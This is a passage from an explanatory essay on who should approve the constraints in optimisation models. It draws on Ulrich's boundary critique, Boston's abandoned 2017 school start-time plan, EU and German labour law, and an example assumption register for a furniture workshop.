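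He argues that no method can prove a boundary right, so the choice is "a question of legitimacy rather than of validity". A solver can therefore calculate how much a rule worsens the result, but not whether the rule belongs in the model. He also argues that experts and lay people are equals on boundary questions. Someone who wants to challenge a plan only has to show that the planners could have chosen differently, which doesn't require knowing more than the specialist. The joiner could do this by asking who will work the extra hours if the workshop makes five cabinets.

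The second claim is convincing for operating policies but much less so for entailed constraints, since a firm can't sell two-thirds of a cabinet, whatever anyone's interests are. The method also has a gap at the end, because Ulrich leaves the final decision to democratic institutions, which most firms don't have. He concedes, too, that choosing whom to consult is itself a boundary judgement. Asking the questions can reveal that a warehouse manager decided alone, but somebody still has to decide who else should have been involved.

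### Boston's school start times

In a well-documented case, people rejected an optimised plan for Boston's public schools because it violated certain limits. In 1990, the city had grouped its schools into three start times and promised to rotate them every five years, but nobody enforced the promise. By 2017, 74% of high-school students started before 8:00, although research suggests that early starts harm teenagers' sleep and learning. Younger children in wealthier neighbourhoods tended to start later than those in poorer ones.

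Three researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had won the district's competition for planning bus routes, and the district then used their methods to reconsider the start times. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2018), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe an optimisation model that gives each school one start time and minimises a weighted sum:

```
minimise  η₁ × cost₁ + η₂ × cost₂ + …
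```

Each cost measures how badly a schedule does on one aim, such as the number of buses or the number of teenagers who start early. The district chose the weights η. Since 2016 it had been asking residents about their values, and their answers produced four main aims: later starts for high schools, fewer young children finishing after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-education pupils, and spending transport savings on classrooms. The district also wanted to achieve these aims equitably.

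The plan did very well on these measures. It cut the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6% and the share of younger pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. It also freed as much as an estimated $18 million for classrooms. In December 2017 the School Committee, which governs the district, unanimously approved the policy behind the plan.

WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that 105 of the 125 schools would get new start times, and that the Henderson School in Dorchester would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. Some schools would have moved from 9:30 to 7:15. After families saw the times, over 8,000 people signed a petition, and the district shelved the plan two weeks after the vote, as UVA Darden recounts.

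#### The missing limits

The objections were about things the four aims left out. Parents had arranged their jobs around the old times, and some would have had children on three different bus schedules.

Boston officials had moved younger children's school hours earlier to keep transport costs down, but parents told GBH that earlier dismissals would make families pay for after-school care instead (*Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times*, 2017). A youth programme surveyed three dozen students, and all opposed the plan. Citizens for Public Schools (2018) explained that later dismissals could stop teenagers from collecting younger siblings or getting to jobs. The sample is tiny, but an adult planning bus routes could easily overlook these constraints.

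The model could have included at least some of them. Bertsimas and colleagues list a penalty for changing a school's current time among the options they explored with the district, and their method also allows costs on pairs of schools, which could represent siblings. A firm limit would have been one line per school:

```
|new start − old start| ≤ 60 minutes
```

This would have ruled out the 75-minute change at the Henderson School and the 135-minute changes elsewhere. A high school that opened at 7:30 could still have moved past 8:00. The schedule would probably have needed more buses, because one bus can serve several schools only if their times are far enough apart.

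#### The case for the plan and the case against it

The district had held 17 community meetings and reached about 10,000 people, according to law professor Ellen Goodman's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019). No schedule could have pleased everyone. At one school that opened at 7:30, only 17% of parents named that time as their favourite, and their preferences varied widely. Bertsimas and colleagues estimate that each extra point of satisfaction in the district's survey could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars.

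A limit on change would also have protected an unfair arrangement. Under the old times, 39% of white students started between 8:00 and 9:00, and they were the only group for whom this was the most common start period. The plan would have raised the share starting in that hour to about 54% in every major racial group. The MIT team noticed that most of the protesters came from wealthier areas, and Bertsimas told K-12 Dive that parents find it hard to see the big picture when a change hurts their own children.

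Wealthy parents opposed the plan, but so did the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, and two other groups, in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*. These groups supported later starts for high schools, but argued that an equal share of the changes would harm parents of colour more, because they more often have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours. The district's survey could have missed this, since fewer people responded at schools with more disadvantaged pupils.

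Drossman and colleagues attribute the failure to people feeling excluded. Goodman argues more specifically that the district had consulted widely but had not made clear how the new times would affect each family or let families try out the model. Ulrich observes that people usually agree on ideals more easily than on particular means. Boston's residents could support later high-school starts and still object to a 7:15 bell for a three-year-old. Goodman thinks that more emphasis on stability might have won support, though with less equity, but she concedes that too many families might have rejected any version.

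Four of Ulrich's questions help to locate the disagreement:

| Question | What happened | What critics wanted, or could have asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the measure of success? | District officials set the weights | Families try draft schedules before officials settle the weights |
| What can't the decision-maker control? | Officials treated transport costs as a limit | Officials show what a larger bus budget would buy |
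| Whose knowledge counts? | Sleep research and the MIT team's expertise | Parents' and pupils' knowledge of jobs and childcare as well |
| Who speaks for those affected but not involved? | Meetings and a survey with uneven responses | Groups representing low-wage families take part before the vote |

The district kept using the bus-routing software, and *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* credits it with a 7% smaller fleet in summer 2017. School start times did not change. In a statement printed in WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*, Superintendent Tommy Chang acknowledged that the plan would have caused disruption and that inequities remained without it.

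### What the law already assigns

Some laws prevent a manager from settling constraints alone. Germany's Works Constitution Act, for example, gives works councils, which employees elect, a right of co-determination over when the working day starts and ends, when breaks fall and how hours are spread over the week. The employer needs the council's agreement, and a conciliation committee decides if they cannot reach one. A planning manager at a German retailer therefore can't adopt or drop "no shift starts before six" alone. The same right covers technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

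Across the European Union, Directive 2002/14/EC provides a weaker right. It requires employers to inform and consult employees' representatives about decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. Member states apply it either to firms with at least 50 employees or to establishments with at least 20. The employer has to listen and respond, but can still go ahead with the decision.

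Platform workers, such as couriers who get their jobs through an app, will have more specific rights under Directive (EU) 2024/2831, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026. Platforms must tell workers which main parameters their automated decision systems use and how much each one matters. For a solver, these would presumably include important constraints and weights. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing such a system or changing it substantially. The directive applies whether or not the system uses artificial intelligence, so it can cover an ordinary optimisation model that assigns deliveries.

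The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, treats some employment systems as high-risk, including AI systems that decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. Employers will have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system, and assign competent people to oversee it. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027. They don't include consulting workers, so the Act on its own gives workers no say over a system's constraints.

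Most of the planning models discussed so far fall outside the AI Act's high-risk employment rules and the platform directive. The workshop's model sets furniture quantities, and the wholesaler's sets hinge orders. A rota that treats all cashiers as interchangeable doesn't allocate tasks by personal traits, though one that gives the busiest shifts to the fastest cashiers may. The Act's definition of AI is also not meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people, so it probably excludes a solver running a hand-written model. It is less clear how the definition applies when a language model wrote the constraints.

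The workshop has only one joiner, so it is too small for a works council or for the 2002 directive to apply. These employment laws also give no rights to customers, pupils or parents. So for many constraints, the law leaves the organisation to choose who decides.

### A proposed allocation

The four kinds of unstated constraint suggest a way to divide the authority. The following is a proposal, and no experiment has tested it:

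| Kind | Who approves it | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed constraint | Nobody needs to, but the language model lists it | Anyone who thinks it is wrong; a specialist if it needs a formula |
| External rule | The compliance officer or a lawyer; for a contract, whoever manages it | The manager, on any margin beyond the rule |
| Operating policy | The manager who can change it and answers for its cost | People who bear other costs of it, before approval |
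| Local fact | Someone who has checked it on site | The manager, who can pay to change the site |

The language model can propose any kind of constraint but does not approve any. Whoever approves a constraint also decides whether it is hard or soft. The specialist shows the approver plans with and without the constraint. A rule inferred from planners' overrides goes through the same process as a stated one. Where the law requires a works council's agreement, the manager's approval is not enough.

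People will sometimes disagree about what kind of constraint something is. A manager might present a habit as a legal requirement because that ends the argument. A useful rule is to treat a disputed constraint as an operating policy until somebody produces a clause or measurement that shows otherwise. If safety is at stake, the constraint should stay in the model in the meantime.

Under this rule, Boston's ceiling on transport costs and a limit on changes to start times would both have counted as operating policies. The School Committee would still have made the decision, but it would have had to compare schedules with and without each limit, and families would have seen actual start times before the vote. The NAACP and its allies asked for something close to this when they wrote that officials should have addressed parents' questions before approving the changes.

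A hearing might not have produced an agreement. The proposal gives families a hearing but not a veto, because a veto would let those with good start times keep them indefinitely. Some families would still have lost, and they would have needed a way to appeal, which Goodman also found missing. A hearing can be as unrepresentative as a survey, so the district would have had to seek out people who don't come to meetings. This process takes time and would be excessive for a wholesaler deciding how many hinges to stock, but it is worthwhile when a policy imposes serious burdens on people who can't easily refuse them.

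### An assumption register for the workshop

The owner can record these decisions in an assumption register, a table with one row per constraint. On 7 October 2026 hers might look like this:

| Constraint | Source | Approver | Hard or soft | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y ≥ 0 and whole | What the quantities are | None needed | Hard | If x and y become weekly averages |
| 4x + 7y ≤ 47 | Brief; joiner's schedule | Owner, with the joiner | Hard | 4 January 2027 |
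| 4x + 7y ≤ 40 (provisional) | Possible collective agreement | Nobody yet; accountant to check | Hard | 16 October 2026 |
| x ≥ 2 | Dealer's contract | Owner; changes need the dealer's consent | Hard | 1 March 2027, when it comes up for renewal |
| x + y ≤ 9, less the benches in reserve | Brief | Owner | Hard | If the workshop is rearranged |
| Two benches in reserve | Owner's policy | Owner | Soft | 4 January 2027 |
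| y ≤ 4 | Owner's sales records | Owner | Hard | 4 January 2027 |
| Cabinets ready by Thursday (not in the weekly model) | Joiner | Joiner, with the door fitter | Hard | If the fitter's days change |

The register should also list limits that somebody considered and left out, such as the clamps, so that nobody adds them again by mistake. When a constraint's review date passes, the approver gets a reminder, since the limit may no longer exist. The constraint stays in force because dropping it automatically could make the plan illegal.

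The best plan is still three benches and four cabinets, so the provisional limit costs nothing at present, but it affects what the reserve costs. Let r be the number of reserve benches the owner gives up and p the penalty she puts on each one per week:

```
maximise    300x + 500y − p r
subject to  x + y ≤ 7 + r
            r is 0, 1 or 2
```

With the other constraints in place, the best weekly incomes before the penalty are:

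| Benches in reserve | If the limit is 40 hours (euros) | If the limit is 47 hours (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| 1 | 2,900 | 3,200 |
| 0 | 2,900 | 3,300 |

Under a 40-hour limit, giving up the reserve gains nothing. Under a 47-hour limit, the best plan gives up one reserve bench if p is below 300 euros and both if p is below 100 euros. The owner can't sensibly choose p until the accountant has answered, so that row has the earliest review date. The choice also affects the joiner, because with one bench in reserve the best plan takes 44 hours of his week instead of 40. Although the reserve is her policy, she should ask him before she changes it.
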